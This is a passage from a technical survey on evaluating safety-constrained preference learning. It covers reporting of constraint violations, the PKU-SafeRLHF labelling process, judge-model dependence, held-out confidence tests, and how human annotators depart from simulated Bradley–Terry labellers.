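Guarantees about averages need a different test. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that hold with high probability from guarantees about the expected loss. Liu and colleagues prove the second kind, bounding the expected amount by which a whole run's average violates the constraint. A method with an expected violation of 0.01 could violate the constraint by 0.2 in 5% of runs and meet it in the rest. A few bad runs therefore don't contradict the bound, and testing it requires estimating the average violation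 over many runs.

### Curves from a growing dataset

Latham and Moharrami use one dataset per seed and add comparisons to it as the sample size grows, so the last two points on each seed's curve share 90% of their data. For maximum likelihood, the correlation between the estimation errors at sample sizes $n<N$ is about $\sqrt{n/N}$, which is 0.95 for 2,700 and 3,000 comparisons and 0.71 for 1,500 and 3,000.

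A smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks because its ten points aren't independent. One unlucky batch near the start can raise the error for much of the curve. Drawing a fresh dataset at each size would take 16,500 simulated comparisons per seed instead of 3,000, which still requires very little computation.

The theorem's probability also applies to one sample size at a time. For all ten bounds to hold at once with 95% probability, the experimenter can use $\delta=0.005$ for each. With 10 features, this makes the radius about 8% larger.

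Sharing random numbers does help when comparing two methods. If both run on the same datasets and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference is a tenth of what it would be with separate datasets, so the comparison needs a tenth as many runs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses this design with five seeds. It calculates the gain from DPO within each seed, and the variation in these gains across seeds is much smaller than the average gain. The experimenter should report the spread of the differences, since overlapping intervals for the two methods are weak evidence about a paired comparison.

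### Reporting violations across runs

The earlier example with five seeds showed how signed shortfalls can cancel. Averages can also hide the difference between a method with small violations and one with large ones. Suppose two methods each have ten runs with these signed shortfalls, where a positive number is a violation:

- **Method A:** 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03, −0.03.
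- **Method B:** 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, −0.02, −0.04, −0.05, −0.06, −0.07, −0.08, −0.08.

If the multiplier is about 1 and other losses are negligible, every 0.01 of shortfall gains about 0.01 of objective. The summaries are then:

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed shortfall | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Average suboptimality, all runs | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share of runs that violate | 30% | 30% |
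| Average violation | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Largest violation | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Average suboptimality, feasible runs | 0.020 | 0.057 |

The first three rows are identical, although Method B's average violation is more than seven times as large. Method B also loses more objective in runs that meet the threshold, but gains from breaking the threshold in other runs cancel out this extra loss in the overall average.

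A report should therefore give the share of runs that violate a constraint, the average violation, a high quantile of the violation and the suboptimality among feasible runs. Ten runs are too few for a 95% quantile. With 59 independent runs, the largest violation is an upper limit on the 95% quantile at 95% confidence, whatever the distribution, which makes it more useful than a count of passes and failures.

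Average suboptimality among feasible runs can still be misleading if a method meets the constraint only in easy environments, because the average then leaves out the hard ones. A scatter plot of suboptimality against constraint violation, with one point per run, makes this easier to notice.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs, because a few outliers can't dominate it. But for constraint violations, the developer most needs to know about the outliers. In Method B, the interquartile mean would drop the two worst runs, which account for 0.25 of the 0.30 total violation. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs whose score exceeds each possible level, which works better here because a plot of violations shows both how often a method fails and how badly.

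### Checking the $1/\sqrt N$ rate

If an error is proportional to $N^{-1/2}$, a plot of its logarithm against $\log N$ is a straight line with slope $-1/2$. The best quantity to plot is the difference between the estimated and true average constraint reward of the learned policy, $\hat W(\hat\pi)-W(\hat\pi)$. Its absolute value is at most $\varepsilon_2$, and unlike the violation it doesn't depend on how far the solver got. The experimenter takes the root mean square over runs at each $N$ and fits

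$$\log \mathrm{RMS}_N = a+b\log N.$$

Five runs at each of ten sample sizes from 300 to 3,000 give a 95% margin of about 0.3 on the slope $b$, assuming independent datasets and normally distributed errors. This margin is small enough to distinguish $-1/2$ from $-1$ but not from $-1/4$. With 100 runs per size, it falls to about 0.06. If the points come from one growing dataset, the usual regression standard error is wrong. The experimenter can instead resample whole curves, one per seed, and refit the slope each time.

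The average signed shortfall isn't suitable for this fit. Overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel, so when the fit is unpenalised and the solver has finished, the average shrinks roughly like $1/N$, while the error of a typical run shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. A plot of signed averages, like Latham and Moharrami's, therefore can't confirm the theorem's rate for individual runs.

Clipping at zero causes a different problem, because it can make the average violation shrink faster than the estimation error. Suppose the shortfall has a standard deviation of 0.10 at 300 comparisons and 0.032 at 3,000, as the $1/\sqrt N$ rate predicts, but the policy's target is 0.05 above the threshold. The share of violating runs then falls from 31% to 6%, and the average violation from about 0.020 to 0.0008. The fitted slope between these two points is about $-1.4$, compared with $-1/2$ for the estimation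 error.

With five seeds at 3,000 comparisons, there is a 75% chance that no run violates the constraint. The average violation is then zero, and its logarithm is undefined. Leaving out the zeros keeps only the results with violations, which makes the average violation seem to fall more slowly than it does. Adding a small constant before taking logarithms makes the slope depend on that constant.

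A falling error curve alone is little evidence of the convergence rate, because errors that shrink at different rates can all look like convergence on an ordinary plot. As the number of comparisons $N$ grows from 300 to 3,000, an error proportional to $N^{-1/4}$ falls by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for $N^{-1/2}$ and 10 for $N^{-1}$.

Even when the slope is close to $-1/2$, part of the error may never disappear. In the previous section's example with ten annotators, their personal differences leave a permanent error of about 0.05 in each reward. If the sampling error falls from 0.28 to 0.09 over the same range, the total error falls from 0.28 to 0.10, a slope of about $-0.45$. Five seeds are too few to distinguish that from $-0.50$. But between 3,000 and 300,000 comparisons, the average slope would be only about $-0.15$, so extending the range of $N$ reveals the problem much sooner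 than adding seeds at the original sizes.

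## Testing on recorded human safety preferences

Nobody knows the true rewards behind recorded human preferences, so researchers have to evaluate the trained policy by other means, such as the fitted reward model, another model, a statistical test or new human labels.

### How the PKU-SafeRLHF labels were made

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes the dataset behind many of these experiments. It has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels. Language models wrote 77.6% of the prompts and were instructed to request something that breaks a stated safety guideline. Averages over these prompts therefore mostly reflect harmful requests.

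Three small instruction-following models from the Alpaca series generated the responses. After generating one response, a model generated ten more candidates for the same prompt. The researchers kept the three least similar to the first response, as measured by Sentence-BERT, a network that turns text into a vector. They then removed garbled text and randomly picked one of the remaining candidates to pair with the first response. The two responses therefore differ more than two independent draws from one policy would.

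The 28 annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with assistance from GPT-4, which gave them a recommended safety label and a written analysis of each response. They could withdraw pairs that were nearly identical or differed only as a matter of taste, which removes some close comparisons. GPT-4 then inspected 20% of each labelled batch, and the batch was relabelled if fewer than 80% of the inspected labels passed. Human inspectors and researchers checked further samples against a standard of 85%.

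Crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 83.8% of the time. These figures partly reflect GPT-4's influence, since annotators had seen its advice. If GPT-4 consistently misjudges some kind of response, collecting more labels in the same way won't average the mistake out.

Papers also use different parts of the dataset under similar names. *Suan* (2026) uses a version with about 27,000 samples, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses one with 10,000. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) gives the size as 83,400 entries. Ji and colleagues report exactly twice as many preferences, 166,800, probably because they count each pair once for the separate judgements and once for the single overall judgement. With 83,400 pairs and 44,600 prompts, many prompts must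 appear more than once, so an experimenter should keep all pairs for a prompt on the same side of the training/test split.

### When the fitted model judges itself

Latham and Moharrami use about 74,000 training pairs and 7,000 test pairs. They turn each prompt and response into 768 features with Sentence-BERT and fit one linear reward for safety and one for helpfulness. The policy only assigns probabilities to the two recorded responses for each prompt and doesn't generate text.

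The reference policy comes from Alpaca-7B, which scores how likely each response is per token. The goal is to maximise safety while keeping helpfulness above a threshold. Latham and Moharrami set that threshold 70% of the way from the reference policy's average fitted helpfulness to the highest average that any choice between the two responses could reach. The results were:

| | Reference policy, training | Learned policy, training | Learned policy, test |
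|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Fitted helpfulness score | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Estimated violation | 0.2394 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

These numbers are good evidence that the solver works on the fitted rewards, but not that the policy is as helpful as people require, because the fitted helpfulness model is used both to set the threshold and to check whether the policy meets it.

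Replacing the fitted helpfulness weights with random numbers could produce nearly the same last row. The threshold would again lie 70% of the way between the reference policy and the best available choice, so the solver could still reach it. The estimated violation on test prompts would also be close to zero, because an average over 7,000 similar prompts would be close to the training average.

The paper's experimental section acknowledges that the scores don't measure true welfare or establish feasibility in the population. The conclusion sounds stronger because it reports "near-zero constraint violation on test data" without repeating that the violation is estimated. The table also omits the reference policy's score on the test prompts, so a reader can't tell how much of the higher test score comes from easier prompts.

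### The theorem doesn't cover this run

The theorem does not cover this run, which uses an adaptive step size and an averaged multiplier. With the crude fixed step $\eta/B^2$, where the KL weight $\eta$ is 0.3 and the fitted weight vector has length $B = 116$, each step would change the multiplier by about 0.000022 times the remaining gap. After 1,000 steps the multiplier could have reached only about 0.005, which explains why Latham and Moharrami scaled up the steps.

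But the theorem allows a much larger step when it is based on the actual spread of the fitted helpfulness scores. If the reference policy gives the two responses roughly equal probability, the reported threshold implies an average helpfulness gap of about 0.68. If the gaps are also roughly normal, the permitted fixed step would be around 1.6, above the experiment's cap of 1. A run that used that step and returned the last multiplier would probably have worked and been covered by the optimisation theory.

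The compared pairs weren't independent draws from the reference policy either. The responses came from three models, and a filter favoured pairs of dissimilar responses, while the reference policy is a later reweighting of the recorded pairs. Latham and Moharrami point out that their extension to a fixed way of choosing pairs is the right framework here, but it still requires independent comparisons and true rewards that are linear in the Sentence-BERT features.

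Even if those assumptions held, the statistical guarantee would be too weak to be useful. Setting the bound $B$ to the fitted length of 116 makes the curvature $\gamma_B$ about $1.7\times10^{-101}$. The required number of comparisons grows with $1/\gamma_B^2$, which is about $10^{201}$. With fewer comparisons, the theorem guarantees only that no reward is wrong by more than $2B=232$, which is far larger than the estimated violation of 0.239.

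A smaller $B$ wouldn't make the guarantee useful, because even at the maximum curvature of 1/4, the simpler explicit bound from the second section, with 768 features and 74,000 comparisons, allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.73 in the predicted reward gaps. That is larger than the average gap of 0.68.

The fitted length helps show how the penalty was scaled, which was unclear in the simulated test. A penalty of $\tfrac{0.01}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on the average loss would have kept the length below 12, because a longer vector would score worse than setting every weight to zero. The penalty here must have been much weaker relative to the data, as it would be if applied to the total loss, so it probably shrank the rewards very little.

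### What the held-out labels could show

The 7,000 test pairs have human labels, which allow a more direct check. For each pair, let $\Delta$ be the true helpfulness gap between the first and second response, $p$ the learned policy's probability of the first response and $p_0$ the reference policy's probability. The true improvement in average helpfulness is the average of $(p-p_0)\Delta$. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator found the first response more helpful and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $y-\tfrac12$ averages $\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12$, which is close to $\Delta/4$ for small gaps, so

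$$\text{improvement}\ \approx\ 4\times\text{average of }(p-p_0)\big(y-\tfrac12\big).$$

The right-hand side depends on fitted rewards only through the policy being tested. If the policy moves about 0.35 of the probability on a typical prompt, 7,000 independent pairs give a standard error of about 0.008, which is small enough to check whether helpfulness improved by the required 0.239. The unknown zero point cancels because the estimate compares the policy with the reference policy. The estimate is less accurate when gaps are large, because $\sigma$ flattens out.

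The check would probably find a small shortfall even if the linear model were correct. The usual large-sample approximation gives an error of about 0.2 in each predicted gap, which accounts for roughly 6% of the variance of the fitted gaps. A policy that follows the fitted gaps also follows their errors, so about 6% of its estimated improvement, or 0.015, would not be real. This shortfall is about 25 times the estimated violation of 0.0006 in training. A wrong linear model could add a larger error.

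### Another model as the judge

Du and colleagues train language models on PKU-SafeRLHF with primal-dual DPO, then score newly generated text with the first-version reward and cost models from the *Safe RLHF* project. The test prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

The strongest competitor is Beaver-v3, an open model trained with *Safe RLHF*. The others include SACPO and its variant P-SACPO. SafeDPO reverses a preference when the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, then runs ordinary DPO. PeCAN comes from the one-shot method, and DPO-Harmless uses only the safety comparisons. Du and colleagues report these results:

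| Competitor | PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 | Primal-dual DPO is worse | Primal-dual DPO is better |
| P-SACPO | Fixed multipliers of 2 to 4 are comparable; the adaptive version is better | Primal-dual DPO is better |
| SACPO, SafeDPO, PeCAN, DPO-Harmless | Fixed multipliers of 2 to 4 are better | Primal-dual DPO is better |

In their abstract, Du and colleagues describe primal-dual DPO's performance as state of the art, but it loses to Beaver-v3 on prompts from the dataset it was trained on. They present the weaker result as a trade-off for lower memory use. That is a reasonable case for the method if memory is scarce, but the memory savings don't make the trained model better.

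The judge is also not very independent of the systems it scores. Beaver-v3 comes from the same project as the judging models, and the adaptive version of primal-dual DPO updates its multiplier with another cost model from that project. These two systems do best on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. The adaptive version scored significantly better than its fixed-multiplier starting point after less than an hour of extra training. The policy may have become safer or may have learned to produce responses that this family of cost models scores well.

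The size of this effect depends on how much error the training model and the judge share. Suppose training raises a fitted score by 1.0, of which 0.8 is real improvement and 0.2 comes from errors in the fitted model. A judge with unrelated errors would measure a gain of about 0.8. If three quarters of the gain from errors carried over to the judge, the measured gain would be 0.95, and scoring more responses with the same judge wouldn't reveal the extra 0.15. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* lists its reward models as "oracle" reward models, a label that can hide this problem because the models have errors of their own.

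Ji and colleagues checked their reward and cost models against human judgments. Annotators rated answers from several models, including some unlike those in the training data, and the reward and cost scores mostly ranked the answers as the annotators did. A cost of zero fell between safety grades 3 and 4, the boundary between unsafe and safe on the annotators' scale. This supports using the cost model on ordinary outputs. Outputs from a policy trained against a similar cost model are harder to judge reliably, because training favors responses whose danger such models underestimate.

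Du and colleagues also use GPT-4 as a judge, which comes from another developer and probably shares fewer errors with the Beaver models. But GPT-4 also advised the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators and inspected their work, so a model trained on those labels has partly learned GPT-4's standards. Agreement between the two kinds of judge would make a ranking of methods more credible, but wouldn't establish that the average true cost is below the threshold.

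### A held-out test of the learned cost

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues from the previous section, returns a candidate model only if an upper confidence limit on its average learned cost meets the threshold. For $m$ reserved prompts, with average cost $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, that limit is

$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is a quantile of Student's $t$ distribution. The reserved prompts are not used in training, so the developer can treat their costs as a fresh sample. If the sample average is approximately normal and future prompts come from the same distribution, then the probability of returning a model whose average learned cost exceeds the threshold is at most $\delta$.

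The printed algorithm compares the confidence limit with zero but doesn't subtract the threshold from the costs first. This makes no difference when the threshold is zero. With a threshold of −12, a developer who copied the algorithm literally would approve models that miss the threshold by up to 12.

With 4,000 reserved prompts and $\delta=0.1$, the test requires the average cost to be only about 0.02 standard deviations below the threshold. Training aims much lower. It adds a margin of

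$$4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,b-1}}{\sqrt b}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}}{\sqrt m}$$

standard deviations, where $b$ is the batch size. With the reported settings this comes to about 0.5 if the batch covers all four GPUs and nearly 1 if it covers only one. A candidate that meets the training constraint should therefore pass the test easily, as all 30 did in the repeated experiment.

The large training margin may also explain why HC-RLHF met the two strictest thresholds and *Safe RLHF* did not. A fairer comparison would give *Safe RLHF* the same margin. If it then met those thresholds too, HC-RLHF's advantage would come from training to a stricter limit, though the held-out test would still be useful for catching failures.

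The guarantee applies to the learned cost, not to human judgement, and the comparisons don't determine that cost's zero point. Subtracting 3 from every cost would fit the comparisons equally well, but a model whose average cost was 2 above the threshold would then pass. Testing on more reserved prompts would make the estimate of the average learned cost more precise but wouldn't correct the zero point.

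Chittepu and colleagues also compare HC-RLHF with *Safe RLHF* using different judges. The next table gives the share of comparisons that HC-RLHF won. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the share excludes ties.

| Judge and criterion | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward model, helpfulness, both responses classed as safe | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini, helpfulness, 100 prompts | 65% | 66% |
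| GPT-4o mini, harmlessness, 100 prompts | 61% | 60% |

The fitted model rates Qwen much more favourably than GPT-4o mini does. The samples aren't identical, but the gap is what one would expect if HC-RLHF had partly exploited errors in the reward model it trained on. For Llama, the two ratings are nearly the same.

GPT-4o mini's harmlessness judgments are weak evidence on their own that HC-RLHF is more harmless. For Llama, HC-RLHF won 46 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 25, which gives a two-sided $p$-value of about 0.06 in a sign test that ignores ties. For Qwen, it won 49 and lost 33, and the $p$-value is about 0.10. The evidence that HC-RLHF is more helpful is stronger, with $p$-values below 0.01 for both models. Each test covers only one trained model per method, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

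### Using fresh human labels

Crowdworkers evaluated *Safe RLHF* more directly by labelling responses from the starting and final models as harmful or not. This comparison doesn't use fitted scores, though it still depends on the annotators' standards. But it measures the share of harmful responses, whereas training constrained only the average cost.

A developer could combine fresh labels with the held-out test of Chittepu and colleagues. People would label the candidate model's responses to reserved prompts as safe or unsafe, and the developer would release the model only if an upper confidence limit on the share of unsafe responses did not exceed a stated maximum. This procedure needs no reward model or arbitrary zero point.

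The test also needs relatively few labels. Suppose the true unsafe share is 2.45%, as crowdworkers found for the final *Safe RLHF* model, and the maximum allowed is 5%. Labeling about 500 responses to independently drawn prompts would give the model roughly a 90% chance of passing at 95% confidence. That is less than 1% of the number of comparisons in the training set. A much stricter maximum, such as one unsafe response in 10,000, would require about 30,000 labels even if none of the responses were unsafe.

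### Varying the amount of real data

The theory's main prediction is how errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, but these experiments don't test this prediction on real preferences. Latham and Moharrami train on datasets of fixed size, as do Du and colleagues. Chittepu and colleagues use 1,000 training examples in one experiment and 72,000 in another, but they also change the base model, and the examples are prompts for policy training rather than comparisons for fitting rewards.

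Ji and colleagues compare training on PKU-SafeRLHF with training on the earlier BeaverTails dataset. After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca2 beat its starting model on harmlessness 94.0% of the time, compared with 63.8% after training on BeaverTails. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and labelling process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

The setup of Latham and Moharrami would easily allow a proper test. An experimenter could divide 64,000 training comparisons into sixteen sets of 4,000, regroup them into four sets of 16,000, and finally use them all together, measuring each learned policy's true improvement with the held-out labels. By the rough noise calculation used earlier, about 56% of the estimated improvement should be spurious at 4,000 comparisons, 24% at 16,000 and 7% at 64,000. If that share levelled off well above 7%, the likely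 causes would be the linear features or the Bradley–Terry model, which more comparisons of the same kind can't fix.

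## Where simulated preferences differ from people's

A simulated annotator generates every answer from one hidden reward function, using a formula the experimenter wrote. Some of the ways people depart from that formula add random error, which shrinks as the developer collects more comparisons, but others add systematic error, which more comparisons don't remove.

### A precise estimate of the wrong value

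Suppose the threshold for the average constraint reward is 0.30, and annotators consistently rate one group of responses 0.1 safer than they are. The learned policy picks those responses 95% of the time. The solver finishes when the estimated average reaches 0.30, so the true average is about 0.205 and the violation is about 0.095.

Sampling error adds to this. The next table uses an assumed standard error of 0.09 at 3,000 comparisons, roughly the typical error in the earlier simulated test, and keeps the 95% fixed for simplicity.

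| Comparisons | 95% interval for the policy's average | Chance that the interval contains the true average | Runs that violate the constraint | Average violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.12 to 0.48 | 82% | 85% | 0.10 |
| 30,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 8% | over 99.9% | 0.095 |
| 300,000 | 0.28 to 0.32 | almost 0 | almost all | 0.095 |

As the amount of data increases, the developer becomes more confident even though a constraint violation becomes more likely. Without the overstatement, the average violation would fall from 0.036 to 0.004 over the same range of data.

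With a multiplier of about 1, the suboptimality here is roughly −0.1, because the policy gains target reward by missing the threshold. If annotators understated safety by the same amount, the violation would disappear with enough data, but the policy would lose about 0.1 in objective value.

A permanent error in the target reward usually does less damage. The certificate from the third section limits the loss from an error of at most 0.1 in every target reward to 0.01 when the KL weight is 0.5, but to 0.1 when it is 0.05.

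A developer who knew that the overstatement was at most 0.1 could raise the threshold by 0.1 and remove the violation. Latham and Moharrami's certificate allows this because it accepts any valid bound on the reward error, including error from a wrong model. But the comparisons don't provide that bound, so the developer needs another way to measure how far off the labels are.

### What the label formula assumes

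The next table lists the assumptions behind most simulated labels and what usually happens when each one fails.

| Assumption | Effect on suboptimality | Effect on violation | Do more comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden reward per criterion | The policy serves a blend of views | Can be large for people whose view the blend dilutes | No |
| Bradley–Terry noise | Often small if the order of responses survives | Permanent, because the scale is wrong | No |
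| Independent answers | Larger than the sample size suggests | Larger than the sample size suggests | Only with new annotators |
| Rewards linear in known features | Reward lost on whatever the features miss | Permanent if the policy favours misjudged responses | No |
| Answers depend only on content | The policy drifts towards a favoured style | Permanent if that style looks safer than it is | No |
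| Criteria judged separately | Usually small | Helpful responses can pass as safe | No |
| Same prompts in training and use | Can go either way | Can go either way | Only with prompts from actual use |

### Many annotators, one reward

People disagree about safety far more than they would if they shared a single reward and rated with a little noise. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses a version of *DICES*, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, with 123 ratings per conversation. The agreement coefficient in that version is 0.24, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

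*PluriHarms* (2026) gives evidence that low agreement among annotators is only partly noise, because annotators' traits and a prompt's content jointly predicted how harmful they found the prompt. For example, political affiliation changed how much weight annotators gave to harm to children. These interactions were statistically significant but small, with coefficients of about 0.03.

Demographics probably explain only part of the disagreement among annotators. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* found only a weak demographic signal in the DICES dataset, whereas *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites the same dataset as evidence that demographics systematically predict disagreement. The first result comes from a regression on demographics that could miss effects that depend on the content. Recruiting a demographically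 balanced panel is therefore sensible but may leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fits an interpretable model to each demographic group's majority label in *DICES* and looks for rules that distinguish the groups, without claiming that group membership causes the differences. A developer could use these rules to find the responses whose constraint reward depends most on who labels them.

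Pooling everyone's answers doesn't recover the average of their rewards. Suppose 80% of annotators consider response A safer than response B by 0.2, and the other 20% consider it less safe by 5. Under Bradley–Terry noise, A wins 44% of the pooled comparisons, so a single reward model fits a gap of −0.24, while the average gap is −0.84. The model overstates A's safety relative to B by 0.60 because each person has one vote per comparison, however serious they think the harm is.

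Sometimes there may be no single constraint reward to recover. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* examines experts' assessments of the safety of mental-health AI and attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms. When experts disagree for these reasons, constraint violation has no definite value until someone decides whose standard the threshold represents.

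### Noise that doesn't follow the curve

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) instead assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they make some errors even on easy comparisons.

A logistic fit that ignores random answers shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. If 10% of answers are random, it turns a true gap of 1 into 0.89 and a gap of 4 into 2.65. Suppose a borderline response has a constraint reward of 0, and the fit uses comparisons with it to estimate the rewards of a mildly safe response (true reward 1) and a dangerous one (−4). A policy that gives the safe response 80% of the time and the dangerous one 20% of the time has a true average of 0 but a fitted average of about 0.18. It would appear to meet a threshold of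 0.15 when its true average is 0.15 too low. Including the random answers in the model fixes the problem if 10% is the right rate.

Experiments on two simulated robots in *Sign-SZPO* show how much a wrong link function can matter. Of the three methods below, only ZPG assumes a logistic curve. The final returns, averaged over 50 seeds, were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic labels | HalfCheetah, linear labels | Hopper, logistic labels | Hopper, linear labels |
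|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |

ZPG had the highest average with logistic labels and Sign-SZPO had the highest with linear ones, so the top method depended on the simulated annotator. Assuming the wrong preference formula can't explain the whole change, because the evolution strategy doesn't assume one and its return on Hopper still fell by 22%, probably because the linear annotator also produced a different amount of noise. Since both annotators were synthetic, the experiment doesn't show which curve people's preferences follow.

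Learning from only the winner of each vote is harder under a constraint. Suppose people compare ten responses with a borderline one, and nine have a constraint reward of 0.1 while the tenth has −4. The votes would class nine of the ten as safe, but the average reward across all ten is −0.31, which violates the constraint. Liu and colleagues' method keeps the size of the differences, but it needs a known curve for each kind of judgement.

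### Answers from the same few people

Preference datasets often come from small panels. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. This screening reduces careless answers, but it favours people who share the researchers' taste.

Suppose 16 people supply 10,000 comparisons in equal numbers, and 1% of the variance in the answers comes from a personal tendency that runs through everything an annotator does. For estimating that tendency's population average, the usual formula for clustered data gives

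$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{10{,}000}{1+(625-1)\times0.01}\approx1{,}380.$$

Even unlimited answers from the same 16 people would be only as informative as 1,600 independent answers. The remaining error is random, but only adding annotators reduces it. A simulation that draws every label independently gives intervals much too narrow for such a dataset.

### What people notice in a response

In most simulations, the method has access to every feature that affects the true reward. Robot experiments show that a hand-written reward can easily leave out something people care about. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the simulated preferences for a running robot depended only on its forward speed. The robot trained on them often moved aggressively and sometimes rolled over, while the one trained on people's preferences moved more naturally.

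*Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports comparisons in which most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The screen displayed each segment's return, which should have nudged people towards the simulated answer. The study had only five volunteers, so it is better evidence that such disagreements happen than of how common they are.

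The length of a language model's response, for example, can sway judgements. Both the human and the simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* preferred longer responses, and training lengthened the outputs. The initial model's responses averaged 278 characters. Drawing 16 responses and keeping the one with the highest fitted reward raised the average to 570.

Those annotators judged overall quality, so the experiment doesn't measure length bias in safety ratings. But if each doubling of length made a response look 0.1 safer without making it safer, this change in length would be enough to produce the overstatement in the opening example. The bias is hard to see before training, when responses have similar lengths, and its effect grows as the policy learns to exploit it.

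The wording of the question also affects ratings. *Just a strange pic* (2025) asked people to rate how harmful AI-generated images were to themselves and to others. Among Latinx annotators, the average score was 0.81 for harm to self and 1.20 for harm to others. A threshold calibrated on one question would therefore represent a different level of harm on the other, and collecting more answers to either wouldn't remove the difference.

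Fatigue could also change people's answers over a long session. Christiano and colleagues used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task in their experiments. They suggest labelling mistakes, inconsistent contractors and uneven labelling rates as reasons why human labels sometimes did worse than simulated ones, but they didn't test fatigue separately. An experimenter can test for it by repeating some pairs early and late in each session.

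### Separate questions and familiar prompts

People may let helpfulness influence their safety judgments even when asked about the two separately. Suppose annotators' safety answers reflect the true constraint reward (safety) plus one tenth of the target reward (helpfulness), because a useful answer makes a better impression. If training raises the average target reward by 1 and leaves the constraint reward unchanged, the policy will appear 0.1 safer.

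Latham and Moharrami's theorem allows for dependent answers, but not for helpfulness influencing the safety reward itself. A simple experiment would randomly assign annotators to answer one question or both, but even those who see only the safety question might be influenced by how helpful a response is. Using pairs that differ in helpfulness but not in safety would test for this influence more directly.

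The prompts can change as well. If a policy averages 0.35 on ordinary prompts and −0.15 on adversarial ones, and 10% of prompts are adversarial, its overall average is 0.30. That is just enough to meet a threshold of 0.30. If the adversarial share rises to 20%, the average falls to 0.25 and the policy misses the threshold, although neither the policy nor anyone's preferences have changed. Latham and Moharrami's guarantee doesn't cover such a shift. Even extending it from a sample of prompts to the population they came from needs further analysis.

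*AlpacaFarm* found that models' simulated scores on its evaluation set closely matched their scores on 200 instructions from real users, with an $r^2$ of 0.97, which is some reassurance about ordinary prompts. However, the researchers had filtered the real instructions to remove toxic and unsafe questions, which matter most for a safety constraint.

### Human and simulated labels on the same task

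Christiano and colleagues ran the same algorithm with human and synthetic labels and scored both by the task's true reward. The synthetic annotator always preferred the clip with the higher reward. On eight simulated robot tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, except on the Ant task. There, human labels did considerably better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

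On seven Atari games, training with 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five runs, so small differences between them mean little. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers supplied the human labels.

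*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested imperfect simulated teachers. These could choose between clips at random with probabilities that depended on the reward gap, make mistakes 10% of the time, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs, or declare a tie. The experiments changed one behaviour at a time, with ten runs per result. Wrong answers often hurt performance badly, but on a difficult walking task, skipping pairs or allowing ties sometimes worked better than answering every question perfectly.

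*B-Pref* helps identify which flaws in feedback a method can't tolerate, but it doesn't compare its simulated teachers with people. It also tests the flaws separately, so it doesn't show how they combine.

*AlpacaFarm* has the most informative comparison for language models. Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from different language models and prompts, and randomly reversed 25% of the training labels. They then ran some of the preference methods twice, once with simulated labels and judges and once with people in both roles. The scores are win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

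| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 responses | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on the best responses) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, which gives a rank correlation of 0.94. The paper's headline figure of 0.98 also includes models that the researchers didn't train, such as GPT-4 and the untuned LLaMA, whose places near the top and bottom were easy to predict.

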